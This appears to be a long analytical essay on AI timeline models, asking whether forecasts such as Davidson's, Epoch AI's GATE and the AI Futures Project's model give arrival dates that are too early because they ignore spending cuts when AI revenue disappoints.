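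In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added revenue to the model for a narrow purpose: to estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The forecasters fitted a curve to the leading developer's revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests:

revenue = today's revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

They then guessed what the leading developer's revenue would be when the Automated Coder arrives, and used the curve to find the capability level that matched it.

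If a shortage of data centres reduced the index's growth from 15 points a year to 10, revenue growth on the curve would fall from tenfold to about 4.6-fold. So the model includes the effect of less compute on revenue, but not the effect of weaker revenue on compute. Revenue on this curve also can't fall unless AI becomes less capable.

The group now has three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive: the revenue curve, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and how much AI speeds up human programmers. All three gave similar dates, which forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers some reason for more confidence. But in the full model all three use the same compute series, so their agreement is no evidence that the series is right. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the group, noted that it had not updated its input series since December 2025.

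The August version also simulates the leading developer's training run directly, partly so the group can estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute. A user could therefore enter a funding cut and see how much it delays the Automated Coder, but would have to guess the cut's size and timing.

### Spending that rises when AI succeeds

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model builds on Cotra's work. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* introduces it as a model of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and how fast takeoff will be. AGI here means AI that can perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI automates more of them as effective compute grows.

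Slides titled *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe an investment loop in which better AI automates more tasks and so has more economic impact, which attracts more investment, which pays for better AI. In the model, investment grows faster after a "wake-up" point, when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks.

Davidson's model is the clearest case of one that can speed spending up but has no matching way to cut it. Its "wake-up", when investment starts growing faster, depends on what AI can do, not on whether anyone earns the expected money from it. Suppose AI could automate 8% of cognitive tasks, but customers paid only half what investors had counted on. Investment in the model would still grow at the faster rate, whereas real investors might focus on the missing revenue.

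In the model, bad news about AI can lead to earlier spending. Suppose full automation needs more compute than Davidson assumed, while automating 20% of tasks needs the same amount as before. This wider range of difficulty makes the easiest tasks easier to automate, so AI reaches the 6% point sooner and investment accelerates earlier. An investor who learned that full automation was further away might well delay spending instead.

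Economists have since described the investment loop more generally. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or compute from outside. In an extended version of their model, which includes investment, more capable AI raises output, and output pays for compute and data that make AI more capable. Output can mean a country's GDP or a single developer's revenue.

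Each link in a loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along the loop gives its strength. In the extended model, progress accelerates by itself when

research loop + loop through training compute and data + loop through research compute > 1

In the research loop, better algorithms lead to more capable AI, which leads to better algorithms. The other two loops need money and shrink to zero if more capable AI produces no extra output. In this model, weak returns therefore reduce acceleration but not spending. Output depends on capability, and every dollar invested adds to a stock of compute, so weak returns slow the stock's growth but never shrink it.

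Cunningham and colleagues leave these investment loops out when they calibrate the model, and they give no arrival date for advanced AI. Because AI developers' spending is "largely financed by external investment", they ask for data on how the cost of raising money responds to changes in AI capability. A model of a downside loop would need this data, but their review shows no published estimate for AI developers.

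### An investor who could cut spending

Epoch AI's economists made investment a choice in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). They imagined a single planner who runs the world economy and divides each year's output:

consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ output

The planner chooses the split that maximizes the value of people's consumption over all future years, counting later years for less. More compute lets AI do more work, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Supply chain bottlenecks make rapid expansion more expensive, so the planner may spread purchases over several years.

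No category in this split can be negative, but any of them can fall to zero. Old chips also wear out:

change in compute stock = new chips bought − chips worn out

If the planner in GATE stopped buying chips, the stock of compute would shrink. The model's equations therefore allow a contraction, unlike Cotra's fixed path. The largest training run is a running total in GATE, so AI would stop improving through training but wouldn't get worse.

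The standard version gives the planner perfect foresight. The planner knows from the beginning how much work each amount of compute will automate, so returns are never worse than expected, and spending can fall only if the planner intended that from the start.

GATE has an optional add-on for uncertainty. The planner starts with several possible relationships between compute and automation. In one, AI eventually automates everything, and in the others, automation stalls earlier. Uncertainty makes the planner more cautious, so it invests less or later than it would with perfect foresight. The planner then learns from what AI achieves.

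Suppose the planner thinks there is a 50% chance of full automation, a 30% chance that AI gets stuck at 40% of tasks, and a 20% chance that it gets stuck at 70%. Once AI passes 40% of tasks, the planner can rule out the lower sticking point, and the chance of full automation rises to 71% (50 out of the remaining 70). Once AI passes 70%, that chance rises to 100%. The planner only becomes more optimistic, because Epoch AI requires the true relationship to end in full automation. In the real world, AI could get stuck, and investors would then lower their expectations and cut spending. Epoch AI excludes that path because it wants to study the transition to AGI.

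A second add-on makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, which lowers research spending. The planner sets its plan once and does not revise it, even when research brings greater benefits than expected.

GATE also has no interest rates or other market prices, and no separate developers, lenders or shareholders. A planner who owns everything cannot run out of credit, so the model cannot produce a credit squeeze like those described earlier. Epoch AI lists a version with competing companies and prices as future work.

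### The models compared

| Model | Date | Spending rule | Feedback upward | Feedback downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Largest run costs $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years to 2040, then slows to a ceiling of 1% of GDP | None | None |
| Davidson's takeoff model | 2023 | Investment grows faster once AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks | Yes, from automation | None |
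| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | 2023 | Past trends continue | None | None |
| *GATE* | March 2025 | A planner divides world output to maximise the long-run value of consumption | Yes, from higher output and expected returns | Cuts are possible, but bad news about automation never arrives |
| AI Futures Project's model | December 2025, updated in 2026 | Compute follows a preset series that allows for slower growth | Through faster research, not higher spending | None, though users can lower compute by hand |
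| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2026 | Output or revenue pays for compute, but the numerical estimate leaves this out | Yes | Weak returns slow growth in compute but cannot reduce it |

The claim that models can raise spending but not cut it fits Davidson's model best. Models with fixed spending paths can't do either in response to revenue, so the direction of their error is harder to judge. A fixed path might be too low in a boom and too high in a bust. Halstead wrote in August that he had become more optimistic about AI capex since the group last updated its inputs.

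### Forecasts that assume full speed

A forecaster can leave out funding trouble on purpose. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates are conditional on AI progressing as fast as technically feasible, for example with no government intervening to slow it. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasters adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, although some of them had assumed there would be none.

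The group's example is government action, but a loss of investor confidence is not a technical limit either, so the condition most naturally excludes it too. The boundary is unclear, because the group had listed investment, along with chips and energy, as something that might slow compute growth. The most sensible reading is that the forecasts include gradual limits on investment but exclude a sudden loss of funding.

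Leaving out the effect of disappointing returns on training budgets is therefore a stated condition of these forecasts, not a mistake. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. These dates assume that developers don't run short of money, so anyone who wants to know when an Automated Coder will actually arrive has to account for the chance that they do.

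The forecasters adjust the model's results by judgement. Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He cited unknown factors and the possibility that weaknesses in AI systems' reasoning and alignment would hold back coding. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and limits on data. These adjustments leave some room for a funding cut, but neither forecaster mentioned a funding cut or estimated how large an adjustment it would require.

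GATE's uncertainty add-on is also conditional, because it assumes that full automation is possible. That assumption is reasonable for studying how an economy would change on the way to AGI, but less so for estimating how likely investors are to keep paying until then, since they don't know that AGI will be achieved.

### Why modellers leave the downside loop out

Simplicity is the reason modellers state most plainly. Epoch AI chose a single planner for "conceptual and computational simplicity", and Cunningham and colleagues also cite simplicity for leaving investment out of their estimate. Even their upward loops would require five more elasticities, such as how much output rises with capability. A realistic downside loop would need more inputs: what investors expect, how much cash each developer has, how much compute it has already contracted, and how lenders react to a shortfall. Forecasters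 would have to guess most of these, so the added complexity might not make the forecast dates more accurate.

Cunningham and colleagues also argue that feedback loops through the wider economy are slower than the research loop. This is a good reason to leave investment out of a study of sudden acceleration, because if AI systems could improve their own algorithms within months, money from new customers would arrive too late to matter much. It is a weaker reason in a forecast that runs to 2030 or 2035, because even with long lead times, investors could lose confidence and cut orders early enough to reduce the compute available before the forecast date.

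Several models also assume that investors can foresee the rewards of AI. Cotra assumed a clear incentive to build transformative AI, and the standard version of GATE has a planner with perfect foresight. Investors who know that AI will eventually pay for itself have no reason to panic over a poor year. But real investors may stop funding AI even if they are right about its long-term returns, because a fund may need its money back or a lender may refuse to renew a loan. GATE's standard version leaves out both the disappointment and the borrowing that could turn it into a cut, because a single planner who knows the future makes all the decisions.

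Another reason is probably that the data include no bad years, although none of these modellers gives this reason. AI models have earned large revenue for only a few years, and that revenue has grown quickly throughout. Modellers can use such data to estimate how fast revenue rises with capability, but not what investors do when revenue falls short. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project described a simple forecast that starts with about $20 billion of revenue and multiplies it by 4.1 each year. It reaches $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The group called the method a little silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but gave it some weight because AI might be an exception.

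Figures from the boom suggest that the loop is too strong to ignore. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 10 times the effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and on the AI Futures Project's curve a 15-point gain corresponds to 10 times the revenue. If developers spent a constant share of revenue on training compute, the loop's strength would be about 1, the level at which it could sustain itself. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year, which would reduce the strength to between 0.7 and 0.85. The same method gives the research loop a strength of about 0.6, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that Cunningham and colleagues think overstates the gains.

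This comparison is rough because revenue has also grown as developers devoted more compute to serving customers, so capability may explain less of the growth. The loop could also be much weaker or stronger in a downturn, since contracted compute would weaken it at first and frightened lenders could strengthen it.

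## The case that leaving out contractions makes forecast dates too early

AI has improved largely because developers have spent more on it each year. A model that lets good returns raise spending but never lets poor returns lower it leaves out the setbacks that would delay advanced AI, so its arrival date, averaged over many possible futures, will be too early. The size of the error depends on how closely AI progress follows spending, which researchers have tried to measure, and on how often and how deeply investors would cut back, which they know much less about.

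### Counting only the good surprises

Suppose an advanced AI system needs a training budget 100 times today's, and forecasters expect budgets to triple every year. The system would arrive in 4.2 years. Now suppose AI returns are equally likely to beat or miss expectations, and that budgets quadruple every year if returns beat expectations but only double if returns miss them.

| How the model treats spending | Wait if returns beat expectations | Wait if returns disappoint | Average wait |
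|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to good and bad returns | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 5.0 years |
| Responds only to good returns | 3.3 years | 4.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Fixed in advance | 4.2 years | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |

The model that responds only to good returns gives a date more than a year too early on average. The fixed path's date is also too early, even though tripling is exactly halfway between doubling and quadrupling, because slow growth delays the date by about two and a half years and fast growth brings it forward by less than one. So the argument is strongest against a model like Davidson's, where spending can accelerate but not fall, and is weaker but still applies to fixed paths like Cotra's. Budgets keep doubling even in the bad case here, and the gap would be wider if they shrank for a year or two.

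A forecaster could avoid this error by choosing a growth rate low enough to allow for bad years, but rates taken from the recent boom don't allow for them. The error matters less for forecasts that report a median, the date by which advanced AI is as likely as not to have arrived. A one-in-ten chance of a ten-year delay adds a year to the average date but may barely move the median.

Modellers still use spending or compute paths that cannot fall. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) uses a model to study how to verify limits on AI development, and in that model total compute doubles every six months regardless of how much AI earns. This simplification is reasonable for that purpose, but anyone who uses the model's dates also assumes that funding never falls short.

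### Why investors wait longer as projects grow

In a 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI explains why compute growth should slow even if AI keeps paying off. It expects investors to increase compute in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, although they could in theory pay for a thousandfold increase at once. The second phase of Colossus, a data centre built for Elon Musk's company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousand times as much would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows whether that would pay off. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI criticises its own GATE model on these grounds, because the model "dubiously" makes it optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI straight away.

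Each of these stages takes longer as the sums grow, because developers run into slower kinds of construction.

| What the developer must do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
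| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess from these figures is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, so investors must wait that much longer to learn whether a stage has paid off. The essay starts from OpenAI, which has over $15 billion of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

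The delay reaches five years because the extra wait recurs at every stage of growth. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, which is less than two tenfold increases and should add less than two years to the lead time. At 2.2-fold growth, though, the developer needs a little over five steps that would each take a year on the old trend. If each step takes longer by the lead time added so far, the first step, from $15 billion to $33 billion, takes two extra months, and the fifth, from about $350 billion to $770 billion, takes an extra year and a half. Together the extra waits come to nearly five years, which matches Epoch AI's result.

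The result is therefore sensitive to the lead-time estimate. Epoch AI uses a year per tenfold increase in its main estimate, but in a caveat it puts the figure at eight months and considers four months plausible. By the same arithmetic, eight months would give a delay of a little over three years, and four months about a year and a half.

The essay gives other reasons for doubt. Investors may not have to wait for sales if better tests of AI can predict what a model will earn. Companies can also build faster than usual (xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days) and apply for permits before they have the money. A government could fund a crash programme, and AI or robots might eventually speed up construction. But Epoch AI may also have missed some bottlenecks, such as the time needed to train enough construction workers. It remains confident that lead times will grow, though it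 is less sure how much they will slow the growth of compute.

Data on real projects fit the table fairly well. For the sites it tracks, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity at 1 to 3.6 years. xAI's 12-month plan for Colossus 2 is at the bottom of that range, so the largest projects are not always the slowest.

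OpenAI's spending has so far grown faster than the essay's trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. At the essay's growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, that would have reached about $35 billion in 2026. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). He put the 2017 figure at about $30 million, which implies average growth of 2.3-fold a year over nine years. The essay therefore had the long-run trend about right, but growth sped up in 2026 instead of starting to slow.

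Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, but now for a different reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's total. They had about 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling it, industry capex would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI thinks only a dramatic acceleration of the economy could pay for that.

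### How much slower compute would slow AI

A delay in compute matters only if it also delays AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured progress by time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026), the research organisation that devised the measure, warns that a time horizon of ten hours does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

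Whitfill and colleagues assumed that time horizon depends on effective compute. It follows that

growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithms)

Here γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a developer that doubles its compute each year has half the growth of one that quadruples it.

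They next assumed that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute, and that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If compute for experiments grows steadily, algorithms settle into steady growth as well:

growth in algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experiment compute

λ measures how much more progress extra experiments bring, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments both keep a constant share of R&D compute, the two equations combine into

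growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in R&D compute

Compute and time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so each doubling of compute came with about one doubling of time horizon.

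Two steady trends can't show that one caused the other, because anything else that grew steadily, such as the number of researchers, would fit equally well. Whitfill and colleagues therefore considered the case where the number of researchers also matters. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and if that continued while compute growth halved, time-horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

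They also tested the first equation on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use the same algorithms but differ in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line, with the same slope for both families. Across 30 data points, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for the family and the benchmark. The share rose to 95% when they adjusted for inefficient training, such as Meta's use of the same text for small and large Llama models. They estimate that γ is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, gives a time horizon nearly three times as long.

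This is decent but limited evidence for the first equation. It covers only two model families, the largest models fell somewhat below the line, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They do not consider the evidence decisive. It also doesn't test the second equation, which accounts for nearly half of the predicted effect of a compute slowdown at their preferred value of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β. Their estimate that algorithmic progress has been 3.5-fold a year is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

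### The seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their estimates of future compute on OpenAI's projections from September 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI to spend $100 billion over five years on backup servers* (2025) put projected spending on server rentals at $350 billion from 2025 through 2030, excluding the backup servers. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that computing power per dollar would improve as fast as it had since 2018.

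On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With OpenAI's projected compute, it would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years rather than four, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the progress toward it has to happen during the years of slow growth. For the same reason, a milestone that AI reaches before 2028 would barely be delayed.

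Whitfill and colleagues describe this scenario as mainly illustrative, and it could understate the delay. When they let the benefit of extra compute decline as models grow, as may be happening with the largest Llama and Qwen models, the delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. But the scenario leaves out the possibility that would most undermine it, a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do AI research well enough for progress to accelerate without more compute. The second equation excludes this by assuming that only compute for experiments speeds up algorithmic progress, however many capable AI researchers a developer has.

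The main question is therefore whether compute or research labour limits progress, and the AI Futures Project's model gives labour a larger role. Soon after the paper appeared, AI was also progressing faster than forecasters had expected. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January already felt much too conservative a month later. If AI is more advanced when compute growth slows, less of the progress to month-long tasks has to happen in the slow years, so the delay is shorter.

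OpenAI has also changed its spending plans several times. Fortune (2025) reported in November that its commitments had reached about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of around $600 billion by 2030, and by July its projection had risen to around $750 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a company presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan notes that this figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so part of the increase may be a change of definition. In December OpenAI's revenue had stalled, but it still had around $750 billion of commitments to the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

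The July plan is about two and a half times the total that Whitfill and colleagues used, but it still implies slower growth in computing power. If spending starts at $50 billion in 2026 and rises at a steady rate to total $856 billion over five years, it grows by about 65% a year. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so each year's spending would buy roughly 2.1 times as much computing power as the previous year's. OpenAI's computing power has recently been growing about fourfold a year. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, time horizon would then grow at a little over half the pace that fourfold growth supported, provided that R&D keeps its share of the compute. With a $600 billion total, it would grow at a little under half that pace.

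The numbers behind the seven-year figure are out of date, but its main assumption, that OpenAI's compute growth will fall well short of its recent rate, still holds with a much larger budget.

### From a slowdown to a contraction

Neither Epoch AI nor Whitfill and colleagues modelled a fall in spending caused by weak returns. In Epoch AI's essay, investors decide after each stage whether to continue, but the 2035 date depends on them continuing every time. In Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, OpenAI's spending grows every year. Compute growth slows because OpenAI planned for it to, and changes in AI revenue don't affect it.

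Epoch AI's stages could easily include a contraction. Suppose that at each of the five steps to $1 trillion, there were a 10% chance that disappointed investors would refuse to fund the next one. The chance of at least one refusal would be 41%. The date of the trillion-dollar cluster would then depend on how far spending fell and how long investors took to return, as well as on lead times. The essay doesn't include this calculation, and the 10% is invented.

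Whitfill and colleagues' formula is harder to adapt, because it would wrongly make time horizon shrink if compute shrank. It relies on a shortcut that turns steady growth in experiment compute into steady algorithmic progress, which holds only while compute keeps growing. In the underlying equation, algorithms never get worse, but they improve more slowly when there is less compute for experiments. Putting a contraction into the final formula would therefore overstate the damage, and a sensible answer would require going back to the underlying equation.

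*Agreements Have a Clock* has a more suitable equation, although compute only grows in its model. The pace of progress is the productivity of AI research multiplied by the square root of research compute, so less compute slows progress without reversing it. With the model's own settings, AI goes from the Automated Coder to a level above the best human scientists in about 18 months. This would take about 32 months if compute stayed flat instead of doubling every six months, and about 45 months if compute halved at the start and stayed there. These delays are long for a model in which AI speeds up its own research tenfold, but they apply to a short period after a very capable AI already exists.

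The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the compute cost of current frontier training runs at about $500 million and of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. It notes that many businesses are struggling to adopt AI, and that companies may sharply reduce their investments if these fail to bring in revenue. Compute growth would then slow substantially, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. Investors have started to worry about such a cut. Kyle Rodda, an analyst at the trading firm Capital.com, attributed the fall in US share prices in October and November 2026 to fears that weak AI revenue would lead to "a pullback in investment", according to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

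To turn that fear into a later forecast date, a forecaster needs a rule that connects revenue shortfalls to spending cuts, and an estimate of how often shortfalls are likely to occur. They also need to know how deep and long the cuts would be, and whether richer companies would buy the compute that others gave up. They must then subtract any slowdown the forecast already includes. The AI Futures Project already assumes that compute growth will slow, so adding Epoch AI's whole five-year delay to its dates would count some of the same delay twice. The size of the remaining error is unknown, but nothing in either study suggests that it would be zero, and a model whose spending can only accelerate will clearly give dates that are too early.

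### Whether an AI crash would differ from the dot-com crash

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published an essay on how AI stocks could crash. One reader replied that the internet, which kept spreading after technology shares crashed in 2000, is a misleading guide to how AI would fare. The reader argued that AI improves because compute and algorithms grow exponentially, and that this growth depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people in the field. If a crash ended the growth in investment, and probably in people too, the reader expected AI progress to slow much more than internet technology did.

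The reader offered the iPhone as a contrast. Apple held over $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a loss of funding would have done little to hold back the phone. The example shows that some technologies don't need ever more money, but it concerns one very rich company. A better reason to separate AI from the internet is that people could go online with existing equipment, whereas a more capable AI model has usually needed more compute than the last one. Existing AI models could still spread through the economy after a crash, much as the internet did, but the reader's argument is about the arrival of more capable AI, which is what timeline models forecast.

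Todd agreed that AI progress would slow a lot if investment in compute fell significantly and stayed down. But he replied that share prices can crash without investment falling much, especially since the largest cloud companies' revenue doesn't rise and fall with the economy. He added that this argument had seemed more plausible when he wrote the essay, before so much compute investment relied on debt and before capex took up so much of those companies' revenue. Both changes make a fall in share prices more likely to reduce spending.

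Todd's other reply was that past investment has already "baked in" a lot of compute growth, so a cut might not slow that growth for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have attracted more money. This partly persuaded the reader, who now thought it less likely that lower investment and weaker AI would reinforce each other enough to slow progress significantly. The reader may have conceded too much, because although compute already under construction delays the effect of a cut, new advances would have to win back investors who had just lost money on the previous ones.

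## The case that a contraction would change the dates little

Todd's point that past spending has already "baked in" compute growth is part of a wider case against worrying about contractions. One argument is that training would survive a bust because the chips, the researchers and the richest buyers would remain. The other is that a bust would mostly be a sign of weak technology, so advanced AI would be late whether or not the money ran out. A forecaster can accept one argument without the other, and the two imply forecast errors of different sizes.

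### Compute already under construction

The compute a developer can use in 2028 depends largely on what it ordered in 2026. Suppose a developer doubles its compute every year and orders everything two years ahead. Suppose also that disappointing revenue makes it stop ordering for one year, and that it then returns to its old pace.

| Time | Compute as planned | Compute after a one-year halt in orders |
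|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 |
| In 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| In 2 years | 4 | 4 |
| In 3 years | 8 | 4 |
| In 4 years | 16 | 8 |
| In 5 years | 32 | 16 |

An AI system that needs four times today's compute arrives on time, and one that needs 16 times arrives a year late. Existing orders postpone the effect of a contraction but don't reduce it, so they protect near forecast dates much better than distant ones. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is mid-2028, and a halt in orders at the end of 2026 would hardly change the compute available before then. A forecast of 2032 would be exposed to the halt unless developers later ordered extra compute to catch up.

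Some of the compute on order may never arrive. Chips arrive faster than a data centre can be built, so a builder can buy them, usually the most expensive part, late in the project. If lenders lose confidence before then, the builder is left with a data centre without chips. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, reports that in November Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion, and that the remaining commitments take effect only if the neoclouds find financing. According to Xataka's *El nuevo cuello de botella de la IA no son los chips*, citing the Wall Street Journal, one neocloud, Nscale, postponed its share sale because the financiers of a data centre for Anthropic wanted tougher terms.

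Part of the "baked in" growth therefore depends on loans that lenders have not yet agreed to make. The argument holds best for hyperscalers, which can pay for much of their construction with cash from their other businesses.

### Moving chips from customers to training

If customers use AI less, developers can train on the chips that were serving them. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. If customers halved their use and Anthropic moved the idle chips to research, its R&D compute would rise by about a fifth. The same change would raise OpenAI's R&D compute by about half, because OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025.

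For a developer that doubles its compute every year, those gains equal about three and seven months of growth, and it can make them only once. A final training run usually needs thousands of chips working in sync, often at one site, so serving chips scattered across sites would be more useful for experiments. This is a minor drawback because experiments already use most R&D compute.

The bigger problem is that revenue can disappoint while customers use more AI than ever. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid use rose 79% in November while the average price of a token fell 39%, so customers spent only 8% more. If Anthropic's serving load grew by 79% with no gain in efficiency, serving would rise from 27% to 48% of its current compute, and research would lose those 21 percentage points.

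The average price may have fallen partly because customers moved to smaller models, which need less compute per token. The record also covers only one month. But a price war would not free the chips that this argument relies on.

### Cheap compute after a glut

Falling demand could also make compute cheaper, as overbuilding did for fibre-optic capacity after 2000. If rental prices fell by a third, a developer could cut its training budget by a third and still train just as much.

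The market moved in that direction in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays more of that report, an executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks. On-demand rents for one of them, the B200, fell much less, by 8.8% between November 8 and 24.

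These falls followed a steep rise. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated in October that B200 rents had risen 120% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. An 8.8% fall from there would leave rents at about twice their January level. EconoTimes reported that chip rents rose in November. Compute was therefore not yet cheap, though it had perhaps become easier to find.

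A glut of compute would help some developers more than others. Most compute changes hands under private long-term contracts, whose prices don't usually change when short-term rents fall. A lab that has signed for years of compute keeps paying the old price, while a rival with few commitments can rent at the new one. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain least because they have committed to so much. Some AI companies were already trying to pass on capacity they had leased, and at one trading event 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. A developer that took over this capacity would have to catch up with the leaders before it could advance the state of the art.

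Chips also age, and the economist Storm (2025) warns in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that AI chips may become obsolete within two or three years. Rents so far suggest that they last longer. Even Nvidia's six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January, and every model that Andreessen Horowitz tracked rented for at least 9% more than steady depreciation over six years would imply. However, the firm invests in AI. Its figures also come from a shortage, when buyers take whatever they can get, so old chips would probably rent for less in a glut.

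Most of the chips would be young when a bust began, though. If the stock has been tripling every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. Ageing would therefore matter mostly in a contraction that lasted more than about three years.

### Buyers who would keep spending

Lenders in 2026 became much warier of the companies that build for the technology giants than of the giants themselves. Xataka reports that the operator QTS's debt for a data centre it built for Microsoft has become more expensive since April, while Microsoft's own borrowing costs have barely changed. Waters describes a $4.5 billion loan that banks were arranging for CoreWeave based on a contract with Meta, while CoreWeave's own bonds yielded about 18%. Microsoft was also renting from fewer neoclouds and building more capacity of its own.

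A credit squeeze could therefore move compute to the richest companies without reducing the total by much. It could also make the largest training run bigger. If one of two equally large labs failed and the other took over its chips, the remaining lab could train a model with twice the compute, although the field would lose a research team and a competitor.

But rich companies have limits too, because their capex already takes up most of their operating cash flow and their shareholders can object. Storm notes that Meta's shares fell 11% in October 2025, despite record revenue, after Mark Zuckerberg said he would increase AI spending "aggressively". A rich company may also keep spending without increasing its budget. Its compute would then grow only as fast as chips improve, far more slowly than it has recently.

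Governments might support AI developers for strategic reasons, but this is the weakest part of the case. Storm expects armed forces and intelligence agencies to keep using AI after a crash, and reports that Sarah Friar of OpenAI suggested in 2025 that the company's investments might need a government loan guarantee. SGGP's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay đầu tư hạ tầng* reports that China's central bank is encouraging banks to lend more to AI and software companies, while banks elsewhere are becoming more cautious. However, encouraging loans is much weaker support than paying for frontier training runs, and the two Chinese developers in Denain and Wu's study had much smaller budgets than OpenAI.

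### Researchers and better algorithms

Better algorithms could make up for some of the lost compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, though with a very wide margin of error. At that pace, a developer that halved its training compute would have 1.75 times as much effective compute after a year as before the cut.

The pace probably wouldn't last, because labs short of money would probably cut experiments first. Some researchers would also lose their jobs, but many of them could join the surviving labs, so the field would lose only those who left AI altogether.

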